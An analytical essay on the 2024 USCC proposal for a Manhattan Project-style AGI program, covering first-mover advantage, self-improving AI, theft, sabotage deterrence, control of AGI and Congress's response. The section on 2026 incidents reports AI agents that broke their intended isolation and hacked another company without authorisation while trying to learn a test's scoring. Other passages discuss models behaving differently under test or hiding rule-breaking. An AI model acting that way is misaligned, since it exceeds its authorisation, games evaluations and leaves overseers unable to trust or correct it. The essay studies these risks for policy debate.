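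## Whether reaching AGI first would give lasting power

The USCC opened its technology chapter by predicting that the country ahead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor" and gain economically for decades. The commissioners expected this especially of technologies with a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain for whoever obtains the technology first. They did not say which technologies these were. They wrote more cautiously about AI, saying that leadership in it "has the potential to reshape the global balance of power".

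In his remarks to Martina and Tong, Helberg cited the history of countries that were "first to exploit" rapid technological change. Exploiting a technology is different from inventing it. Karl Benz built the first practical car in Germany, but the United States came to dominate the industry because Henry Ford and his rivals learned to mass-produce cars.

Kuiken told Axios that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover", explaining that he trusted American democracy with AGI more than the Chinese government. That is a reason to want an American AGI, but it doesn't show that the country in second place would stay there. His warning of "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" makes that stronger claim, which needs a separate argument.

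At the February 2024 hearing, Helberg argued that technological parity would be a defeat for the United States because China has a larger population. This argument assumes that China can catch up, and if it can, reaching AGI first would give the United States only a temporary lead.

### How a lead could last

A country that built AGI a year before its rivals would need some way to make the advantage permanent. AI might speed up AI research so much that the lead kept growing. The government might also use AGI for military purposes before anyone else had it, or keep rivals from getting the chips they needed.

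*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the clearest account of self-improving AI as a route to lasting power. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, the developer could make a decade of progress in a year. The first mover's advantage might then last for years or indefinitely.

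They also describe two levels of military advantage. A cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a rival's infrastructure would let its owner subdue other countries, but a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate. To gain what they call a "strategic monopoly", the leader would have to overcome that deterrent, perhaps by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher or by building a reliable missile defense. China has nuclear weapons, so an AGI that couldn't neutralize them would give the United States great influence but not control.

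Experts disagree about whether reaching AGI first would give a country lasting power. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors. If it spread them, the first country to build AGI would soon face more dangerous enemies, including small groups. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* attributes the race to hopes of upending the military balance and quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei on an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States without an equal, but that advantage shrank as China grew, so it is a poor precedent for a permanent one.

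The commission's best argument for a lasting advantage was about chips. It expected export controls to help the United States keep its lead in compute, and it explained how Nvidia's lead reinforces itself. Since 2004, Nvidia has been developing CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on its chips. About four million developers used it in 2024. Developers who know CUDA want Nvidia chips, and each sale gives other developers more reason to learn CUDA.

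The same chapter describes a follower overcoming this kind of advantage. In 2019 the United States cut Huawei off from the licensed version of Android, Google's phone software, and some American technology publications expected lasting damage. Huawei developed its own system, HarmonyOS, which was running on more than 900 million devices five years later. The commission attributed this success to Huawei's huge home market and state support, and a Chinese AGI developer could expect both.

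Chip controls may also protect less than the commission hoped. Luong warned in her 2026 staff paper that even successful controls on training compute might not stop China from gaining an industrial advantage. Open models need less computing power to deploy, so Chinese factories can use them to collect valuable production data without the most advanced chips.

The commission also wrote that military AI might give either country an edge in an Indo-Pacific conflict, which is a much smaller claim than permanent dominance. Neither the AGI proposal nor the chapter's key findings mention AI that speeds up its own development, the mechanism that would most clearly set AGI apart from earlier technologies.

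### What to do with a one-year lead

In a comment that Lovely reprinted, Gwern asked supporters of a race what would happen next if the United States reached AGI a year, or at most two, before China. Gwern argued that other governments would learn that AGI was possible and pick up clues about how to build it, and that China would probably declare an emergency and start racing.

Gwern listed what the winner might do before China caught up. It could hack Chinese AI programs on a massive scale, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China. It could also license its AGI to the Chinese government, or enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 percent until China's AGIs arrived. Aggressive options could start a war, but the winner would eventually lose its lead if it chose a peaceful one.

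He also rejected the answer that the AGI would think of a plan, because even a clever plan is useless if the government isn't willing to carry it out. In the late 1940s, for example, the United States could have tried to preserve its nuclear monopoly by destroying Moscow, but it was never going to do so.

The commissioners' proposal calls for acquiring AGI but does not address whether getting it first would give lasting power. A supporter could reply that even a temporary lead is useful. With a year's lead, the United States could use AGI to find and fix weaknesses in its software, improve its defenses and negotiate with China from a stronger position. This is a sensible reason to prefer finishing first, but it is a much weaker claim than that the power would last, and it would justify taking less risk.

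A bolder reply is that a year's lead could become more valuable over time. The table uses invented numbers to show how many times more capable American AI would be than Chinese AI under three patterns of growth, assuming China follows the same path as the United States exactly one year later.

| Pattern of growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
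| Steady doubling | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Accelerating | 2 | 4 | 8 |

China is one year behind in every scenario. If growth slows, the delay soon makes little difference, but if growth accelerates, American AI is eight times as capable as China's by the third year. The case for lasting power therefore depends heavily on whether AI is accelerating AI research. A shortage of chips would also lengthen the delay, while copying American methods would shorten it.

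### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to determine whether AI progress had become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding researchers and chips.

Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also reported that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

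These statements are good evidence that the companies use AI heavily in their research. They are weaker evidence of faster progress, because more code is not necessarily better code, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase may have started from a tiny share. The companies also chose which figures to publish.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback would have to be. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms had both been roughly tripling each year, so they assumed that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 percent more efficient. That gain adds about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. To keep the process going, those 0.065 points must add at least another 1 percent to research effort, which means a full point must add at least about 15 percent.

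They then compared this threshold with the experience of Anthropic's engineers, who estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

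The true figure could well be lower than 9 percent, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains also came from 16 points of progress, each point added 2 to 4 percent. Faster engineering also speeds up only part of the research, since many experiments have to wait for chips.

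But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their estimates of algorithmic progress date from 2024, and they had almost no direct data on how more capable models affect total research effort. A modest error on either point could move the result across the threshold.

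Even if acceleration began, it might not last. Developers could run short of data or of chips for experiments. AI might also speed up some parts of research and not others. For example, if training software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. The leader would then pull ahead for a while before slowing down, and a follower could catch up.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from those that matter to the wider economy. An AI could become very good at raising other AIs' test scores while improving only slowly at running a factory. Narrow abilities would not be enough to give a government lasting power, although progress in software alone might give it a dangerous cyberweapon.

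Still, these findings give the commission's premise some support. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI progress accelerated, small differences in technical skill could lead to large differences in power between companies or countries. A chip shortage could also strengthen the American position, because the country with more chips could run more experiments. As of 2026, a self-reinforcing lead was a real possibility, but the available data did not yet show one.

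### Fast followers

China might not need to win the race if it could copy the winner cheaply. A fast follower knows which approach worked and can skip the failures. Steve Hsu's contacts in China expected this, and Gwern summarized their view as the Chinese making the money while Americans got the historical credit. The USCC quoted Yasheng Huang, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who similarly said that China was "incredibly good at scaling an existing invention" but "not very good at making breakthroughs".

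However, copying AGI would not by itself get a whole economy to use it. Ding (2023), a political scientist at George Washington University, made this argument to the Senate Intelligence Committee, drawing on his paper about China's "diffusion deficit". He thinks analysts who count a country's inventions overlook how well it spreads new technology through its economy, which he considers central to the rise and fall of great powers. Delaney, covering the testimony for the South China Morning Post, reported his warning that American analysts were overestimating China's ability to deploy AI.

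The commission also wrote that China still struggled to turn its growing research and patents into "groundbreaking innovations and economic benefits" and lacked highly skilled workers. Huang and Ding could both be right, because a country can build millions of cheap electric cars while its hospitals and small firms are slow to adopt new software. China might manufacture AI products cheaply for export but gain less from AGI at home than the fast-follower argument suggests.

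Ding limited his claim to economic growth and said that his testimony had less bearing on other threats to national security. An army can use AGI to design weapons or break into computer networks even if few businesses have adopted it. A diffusion deficit in China would therefore do little to protect the United States from AGI used by the Chinese military.

His argument also weakens the commission's case, because if using a technology widely matters more than inventing it, the United States could build AGI first and still lose the economic contest by adopting it slowly. By 2026 Kuiken himself was worried about deployment. According to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, he told Reuters that there was "a bit of a deployment gap" between the two countries in embodied AI, which includes robots and self-driving vehicles. He thought the gap had already begun to compound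 and would continue to, which would give a lasting lead to the country that puts the technology to use.

### Theft and the atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence detailed information on the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. The stolen designs saved Soviet scientists time, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. In July 1949, the CIA had estimated that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

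The United States' four-year nuclear monopoly gave it less power than one might expect. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first and was unwilling to start another war, though Hendrycks and colleagues note that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, American officials considered crippling China's nuclear program, but the United States accepted a new nuclear rival rather than fight a war to prevent one, as it had with the Soviet Union, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

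AGI could be easier to steal than the bomb. A finished model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them gets a working system, whereas a thief with bomb plans still needs plutonium. Hendrycks and colleagues think that at most AI companies, a spy would need only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, to steal a model. A secret government program could guard its work better, but many of the best AI researchers in the United States are Chinese citizens, and the program would lose talent if it excluded them for security reasons.

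The United States might keep its lead even if China stole its AGI. China would need enough chips to run many copies, and export controls could limit how many it had. If American AI were improving quickly, the stolen model would also soon be out of date. But China could also use the stolen AGI for AI research, so theft would do the most damage when the United States expected its lead to grow.

### Sabotage before the finish

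A rival might also decide not to let the winner finish. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already restrains governments, and they call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return. Their argument runs as follows:

1. One country openly tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others.
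2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival whether the project succeeds or its builders lose control of the AI.
3. The rivals find the project through satellite images and spying.
4. They disrupt it before it is finished.
5. Every government can foresee this, so none of them makes the attempt.

The rivals could begin by spying and then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, they could openly attack the data centers or their power supply, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles, and as a last resort start a wider conflict. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program, is a precedent for secret sabotage.

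A government could try to protect its data centers by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. They would rather have governments agree to leave data centers unfortified, place them far from cities, allow inspections and make clear how they would respond to specific actions. They hope the standoff would eventually give way to slow, jointly supervised work on superintelligence.

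"Superintelligence Strategy" presents the commission's AGI proposal as an example of the bid for dominance that would provoke an attack. But the paper describes a desert compound full of researchers and a stated aim of strategic monopoly, and the commission mentioned neither. Large contracts with several companies would give a rival more targets and make it harder to tell which one mattered. China might still take the name "Manhattan Project" as a statement of intent.

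Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends on the idea that AGI could bring lasting power, since a rival would hardly risk war to prevent a brief American lead. Beijing has more reason to sabotage the program the more it believes the commission's premise.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, especially if there were strong evidence that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But it warns that sabotage would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it for good, and could escalate into a military conflict. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

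The threat might also be hard to believe. A missile strike on an American data center would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and China might prefer to accept an American lead. Even if China were willing to act, it would have to know when, and satellites cannot show that researchers have found a much better algorithm. If AI research accelerated sharply, the time between the first clear warning and a finished system could be very short.

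Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the standoff already exists, yet American companies still spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that rivals have reason to tolerate ordinary commercial AI and would attack only a project that threatened to dominate them. But the commission wanted to pay companies that sell commercial AI, and these companies could use the same data centers for commercial work and the government project. Without inspections, China would have trouble telling the two kinds of work apart, and it might sabotage projects that were no threat to it. The United States could do the same to Chinese projects, so a program meant to bring AGI sooner could delay it in both countries.

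## Whether the United States could control the AGI it acquired

Reaching AGI first would give the United States power only if the system did what the government wanted. The proposal's use of the word "acquiring" leaves out this condition. Guards and locks were enough to control an atomic bomb because it does nothing until someone sets it off. An AGI would choose its own methods for long tasks and might work too fast for anyone to follow. The government could own every computer the AGI ran on and still not know whether it would stay within its instructions.

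Researchers try to solve this problem in two ways. Alignment means giving an AI goals that match what people want. Control, in the narrow technical sense, means limiting what the AI can do, so it can't cause serious harm even if its goals are wrong. Both become harder as the AI improves, since people eventually have to judge work they couldn't do themselves.

The commission's definition of AGI makes it especially hard to defend the premise that the United States could control it. A system that beat the best humans "at every task" would also beat them at finding software flaws, persuading its supervisors and hiding what it had done. A system that only matched humans would be easier to supervise, but it would be less likely to give its owner lasting power. The commissioners' argument depends on an AGI that is strong enough to dominate other countries and still obeys its owner.

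### What the commission wrote about safety

The proposal has no safety condition. The commissioners did not ask for tests before anyone used the system, or for an official with the power to stop the work. Their only guidance on speed was that companies should move "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership".

In its technology chapter, the USCC treated AI safety mainly as a matter of Chinese diplomacy. The commission described talks that China joined and a paper that China sent to the United Nations in December 2021. The paper urged countries not to use AI to "seek absolute military advantage", but allowed for "legitimate national defense capabilities". In May 2024 an American official said the United States would welcome a commitment from China and Russia that only humans would control nuclear weapons, and Chinese officials did not publicly respond. This is reasonable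 to report, but it has no bearing on whether American engineers could control an AGI.

The commission's discussion of China's armed forces did describe ways AI can fail. A model trained on little data from real wars might give commanders false assessments. An enemy could poison its data, and its fast advice could push leaders into hasty decisions. The commission thought such worries might make Chinese leaders more reluctant to trust AI with high-stakes military judgments. It did not ask whether American leaders should have the same worries about the far more capable system it wanted them to acquire.

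When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. This answer has the same gap, because he took for granted that either government could control it.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. Three days before the commission's report came out, Euronews (2024) quoted him calling the contest to build AGI first "just a suicide race". He applied the phrase to the AGI proposal on November 20, in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024).

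The statement is short, and Tegmark had given a fuller version of the argument that October in an essay called *The Hopium Wars*. "Hopium" is slang for false hope, in this case the hope that the builders of AGI could control it. The essay attacks a strategy that Amodei had called an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI, use it for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined them. Taken together, the statement and the essay make this argument:

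1. An AI that solved problems better than people would also do better AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly.
2. Nobody has a reliable way to control such a system or to align its goals with human ones.
3. Developers will probably build AGI before anyone finds a way.
4. A race makes this more likely, because both sides will cut corners on safety.
5. The first AGI will therefore escape its makers' control, and both countries will lose.

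Tegmark wrote that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas in a suicide race both sides "lose massively if either one crosses the finish line".

The first step is plausible but uncertain. Work by Cunningham and colleagues on self-improving AI suggests that a shortage of chips or slow experiments could limit how fast an AGI improved itself. People would then have more time to notice a problem and shut the system down.

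The second step of Tegmark's argument is the strongest. He pointed out that most alignment work trains language models not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to want harmful things, just as a person with hateful views can learn never to voice them. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with long-term memory, other programs and tools, and thought that research on aligning such combinations had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish an actual plan.

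But Tegmark overstated how far experts agree with him. He wrote that selling AGI as good for national security "flies in the face of scientific consensus", and cited a 2023 warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed. That one-sentence warning called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It did not say that nobody could control AGI, and the three executives kept trying to build it. In his own October essay, Tegmark acknowledged that Amodei and Aschenbrenner take the danger seriously but expect to stay in control.

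He also accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable. The commission in fact ignored the question of whether AGI could be controlled, which is a serious failing in a proposal of this size but is not fraud.

The third step is a forecast, and the conclusion depends on it. The prediction of "no winner" is based on there being "no known method" today, but researchers might find one before anyone finishes an AGI. Tegmark thought this very unlikely if companies simply kept scaling up. In the essay he compared AGI to flight. Engineers built flying machines long before they could build a mechanical bird, and he argued that thinking machines had likewise come before an understanding of how brains work.

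Even if Tegmark is right about the timing, the winner might not lose control. Several imperfect safeguards might be enough together, or the system might follow instructions well for reasons nobody fully understood. His premises support the claim that the winner could easily lose control, which is weaker than the claim that the race has no winner.

Racing to AGI, as the commission proposes, could be a mistake even if the winner would probably keep control of it. Suppose that, for the United States, an AGI it controls is worth 100, one that China controls is worth 20, one that nobody controls is worth 0, and a world that holds off on AGI is worth 50. If the United States had a 70 percent chance of winning the race and the winner were certain to keep control, racing would be worth 76 on average. A 34 percent risk of losing control would cut that to about 50. At any higher risk, the United States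 would do better if nobody raced, even if most races would end with one country in control. Other scores would give a different threshold, but it would rarely be close to 100 percent.

The calculation changes if China will build AGI whatever the United States does. If China, working without a rival, had a 20 percent chance of losing control, staying out would be worth only 16 to the United States, and racing would be better unless it raised the risk of losing control above about 79 percent. To persuade someone who is sure that China is racing, Tegmark therefore does need to show that loss of control is very likely. The weakness of the public evidence that China is racing helps his case as much as anything he says about the technology.

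Tegmark expected both governments to hold back out of self-interest, because neither would want its own companies to build something that could overthrow it. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024), he told a conference in Lisbon that he believed the two countries would ensure safety standards. But a government will hold back for this reason only if it believes it would lose control. Kuiken's answer to Axios shows that an official can know about the risk and still want to go first.

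### Tool AI as an alternative

Tegmark wanted the United States to build what he called tool AI, which people can control and which helps them with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Regulators would approve these tools much as they approve medicines and aircraft. A company could sell an AGI only after showing, with numbers, that the risk of losing control was acceptably low. As an example, he cited jet engines, whose makers must keep the failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. He wanted the rules for potentially uncontrollable AGI to cover development as well as sales.

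This would meet much of the military need the commission described. Dean Ball, who set safety aside in his own criticism of the proposal, wrote in Hyperdimensional that many of the military uses in the report, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, probably don't depend on huge general-purpose models. A country could lead in those uses without racing to AGI.

Defining tool AI as whatever people can control doesn't help a regulator decide whether a particular system qualifies. Engineers can run a jet engine for thousands of hours and count the failures, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for an AI that might behave differently when it recognizes a test. Tegmark's standard might therefore amount to a ban on AGI for many years. He would accept that, and wrote that beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

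### Whether the safety community helped cause the proposal

Some people who worried about AI blamed themselves for the proposal. The day the report came out, a user named Larks posted the Reuters story to a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good and has funded much of the research on AI safety. One commenter in the thread, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Larks, 2024), said they had spent the day crying. They called an arms race about the least safe approach possible and wrote that the community had contributed to it, because many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essays, *Situational Awareness*.

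Another commenter disagreed and asked whether the community had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter on the race with China the way he did. Someone replied that he owed much of his influence and intellectual growth to the community's people and ideas. The skeptic accepted this but didn't think it made everyone responsible. The skeptic argued that there would have been no atomic bomb without the physicists of the 1930s, but it wasn't clear that better ethical norms among them would have prevented it.

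Other commenters thought the community had done more harm by supporting export controls on chips. One called the controls a declaration of hostility that would force the two economies apart and make a race more likely. The US government did adopt export controls, whereas nobody has shown that Aschenbrenner's essays influenced the commissioners. Safety researchers may also have contributed less directly, by telling officials for years that AGI might come soon and would be enormously powerful. An official who believed this but not the warnings about control would have good reason to want the United States to have it first.

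Readers of LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, reacted less uniformly. In *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, one predicted a "soft nationalization" in which the top three AI companies would come to depend on government contracts for much of their revenue. The same reader imagined a worse result, in which officials picked one company for political reasons, gave it a great deal of money under a vague contract and failed to supervise it. Another thought that, AI risk aside, the government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognized that AGI was possible. That reader also searched the full report for "alignment" and did not find it used in the AI sense.

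The disagreement has continued. Tegmark later wrote that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps, one of which wanted to race to superintelligence "safely". The forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* quotes him and concludes, "with dismay", that most of the money and influence in effective altruism was in that camp. Someone in that camp could support a government program if it made the race safer.

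### The safety case for a government program

One argument for a government program is that a single national project would end the race already under way between companies. Government security experts could make the project's models harder to steal. If the project pooled the country's chips, it might also get far enough ahead of China to slow down at the most dangerous stage, when AI is passing from human-level to superhuman ability.

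The last point means that the project would hurry at first so that it could slow down later for safety work. Suppose the leading American company is six months ahead of China and needs eight months of safety work before its next step. If it stops to do the work, China passes it. A national project with a 12-month lead could do the same work and still be four months ahead.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note published two weeks after the commission's report, finds most of these advantages uncertain. China might respond by pooling its own chips, which could cut the 12-month lead back to six months. It might also try harder to steal the models. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause. Regulation could reduce racing between companies without a merger. Competition also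 sometimes makes companies safer, because they look for flaws in each other's products and want to appear responsible.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Outsiders would have less chance of discovering misconduct, and someone inside could secretly train the AGI to be loyal to a small group, which might then use it to seize the government. Whether the United States could control AGI is therefore also a question of who would control it, because an AGI that perfectly obeyed a few officials would still endanger the country.

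Most of this debate is about a different program from the one the commission described, which was large contracts with several companies. Those contracts would leave just as many competitors, possibly with more funding. They would not pool the companies' chips, so they would not make time for a pause. The most practical safety argument for such a program is that the government could use the contracts to require strong security, outside testing and a right to stop the work, but the commissioners asked for none of these terms.

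Few people have applied the safety case to the proposal itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) comes closest. It quotes the proposal as an example of growing government interest in AGI, then considers what safety features a single project under direct government control should have. It doesn't argue for starting one. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, shares the commission's goal of American leadership in AGI but argues that the Manhattan Project is too narrow a model and that a broader program like Apollo would better serve safety and security. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* reports that Hendrycks, although he runs a safety organization, opposed such a project with his co-authors because China might retaliate.

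### What AI agents did in 2026

When the commission published its report, the debate over control relied mostly on theory and small experiments. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had authorized them to attack.

METR published the findings of its independent investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, an ordinary goal that they pursued by means their developers had not allowed. As far as METR could tell, they weren't trying to harm Hugging Face or gain power.

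According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. OpenAI didn't realize that its agents were probably responsible until July 20, after Hugging Face had announced the breach. A developer that needs a week to discover what its agents did would have little chance of stopping a much faster system in time.

In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem before the release, which suggests that testing can work. But keeping a model from the public doesn't make it safe for the people who keep using it. A government AGI program would use its best system internally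 from the start, where a failure could do the most damage.

Both cases support Tegmark's second step, at least for present systems. One of the world's leading AI companies could not reliably keep its agents within bounds, two years after he wrote that nobody knew how. The cases give less support to his claim that a competitive race leaves "no opportunity" to work on the problem. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack. Two weeks is very short for a problem researchers have worked on for years, but the pause shows that a company can stop some training for safety reasons while its rivals keep going.

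The evidence is less informative about AGI. OpenAI's agents broke in during a hacking test the company had set them, which is not good evidence of how they would behave when managing a power grid or writing a report. People also regained control once they understood what had happened. A more capable system might understand its limits better and respect them, or it might get better at hiding that it had crossed them, and testers might not be able to tell the difference. If engineers correct an agent whenever they catch it breaking rules, it may learn to follow the rules or only to avoid getting caught.

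## What Congress did with the proposal

Only Congress could create the program the commission wanted, pay for it and grant the broad contracting authority. By December 2026 it had done none of this, and it had not directed the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a DX rating. No known bill would have done any of these things. One could have gone unnoticed, because members introduce more than 10,000 bills in each two-year Congress and a sponsor might have avoided the term AGI. Congress could also have paid for secret work through the classified annexes to its defense and intelligence laws. During the Second World War, a few congressional leaders approved money for the atomic bomb without telling most members what it was for. But the commission made its proposal in public, and lawmakers who liked it had no obvious reason to hide their support.

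### How members responded

The first news stories contain little reaction from Congress. The Washington Times gave the AGI proposal a full story and quoted Kuiken, while Fox News (2024) gave it one paragraph in a story mostly about trade. Neither story quoted a legislator. Fox News said Congress had become more likely to end China's permanent normal trade relations status because Republicans had just won both chambers.

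Axios reported in February 2025 that the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and administration officials. Congress was busy with reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Axios expected work on specific bills to pick up later.

Members of both chambers had been working on their own AI plans. In May 2024 four senators led by Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy. They noted that people disagreed about what AGI was, and asked committees to define it better, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then decide what to do. The commission made its recommendation six months later without doing this first. In December 2024 a House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, favored moving in small steps and made 89 recommendations on AI, none of which called for a crash program for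 AGI.

Some members who later spoke about AGI worried about losing control of it. At a hearing of the House select committee on China in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released before people knew it was safe. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an AGI and leave the whole world to deal with it.

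The same committee later heard testimony against one of the proposal's main premises. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told members in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI. He said they were developing everything from chips to applications because they wanted to put AI to use. The hearing was about Chinese theft of American AI, which would be a serious problem whether or not China wanted AGI.

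*US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) described support from both parties, at another hearing that June, for keeping the American lead in AI. This is weak evidence of support for the AGI proposal, because a senator who wants to stay ahead of China might prefer tighter export controls, lighter regulation or more power plants. Other members of Congress wanted to slow the industry down. In December 2025 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers, which the commission wanted to subsidize.

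### Money for AI research

The reconciliation bill became law on July 4, 2025. It gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare the national laboratories' scientific data for use in AI, in partnership with industry, and to begin work on self-improving AI models for science and engineering.

This is probably the closest Congress has come to funding what the commission wanted. The money was for building AI, and many researchers expect self-improvement to be part of the path to AGI. But its purpose was scientific research, and the sum is about 0.02 percent of what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. The law also funded specific military uses of AI, including $450 million for naval shipbuilding and $250 million for Cyber Command, but these don't require progress toward AGI.

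The Senate had already considered a much larger program. In July 2024 Joe Manchin, the chairman of its energy committee, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican on the committee, introduced a bill to authorize about $2.4 billion a year for five years for AI work at the Department of Energy, including research centers, computing and the study of AI risks. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. A supporter of the commission's proposal could have used it as a first draft because it specified an agency, a budget and a list of tasks, although it wasn't an AGI program.

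### The Pentagon's steering committee

In December 2025, Congress included a provision on AGI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026. Section 1535 required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, whose other members are senior military and civilian officials.

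The committee has to:

- propose how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern AI more advanced than anything it now uses, including systems that approach or achieve AGI;
- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, such as more capable frontier models, AI agents and new kinds of computing;
- assess what rival countries are doing in the same areas;
- work out how AGI could affect military operations, and how people could keep the ability to override it.

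Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the committee closes at the end of that year.

Section 1535 mainly requires a study, along with some internal rule-making for the Pentagon. It doesn't set up a laboratory or pay anyone to train a model. The committee could recommend a large program, but Congress would have to approve it separately.

The assignment covers much of what the commission's case left out. Officials must examine whether AGI is coming, whether people could control it and what China is doing. Congress treated these as open questions and asked for answers in 2027, whereas the commission had wanted it to fund a program as if the answers were already known. Kuiken would presumably object that this wastes two years, because he expected China's progress to come as a surprise.

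### Bills to regulate advanced AI

A month after the commission's report, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Despite its name, it was a safety bill that would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models for risks such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The bill expired two weeks later when that Congress ended.

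The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act goes further. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, an amount only the largest training runs had reached. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to start a program to test models for dangers such as loss of control and use by adversaries. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over a model's code, training data and weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

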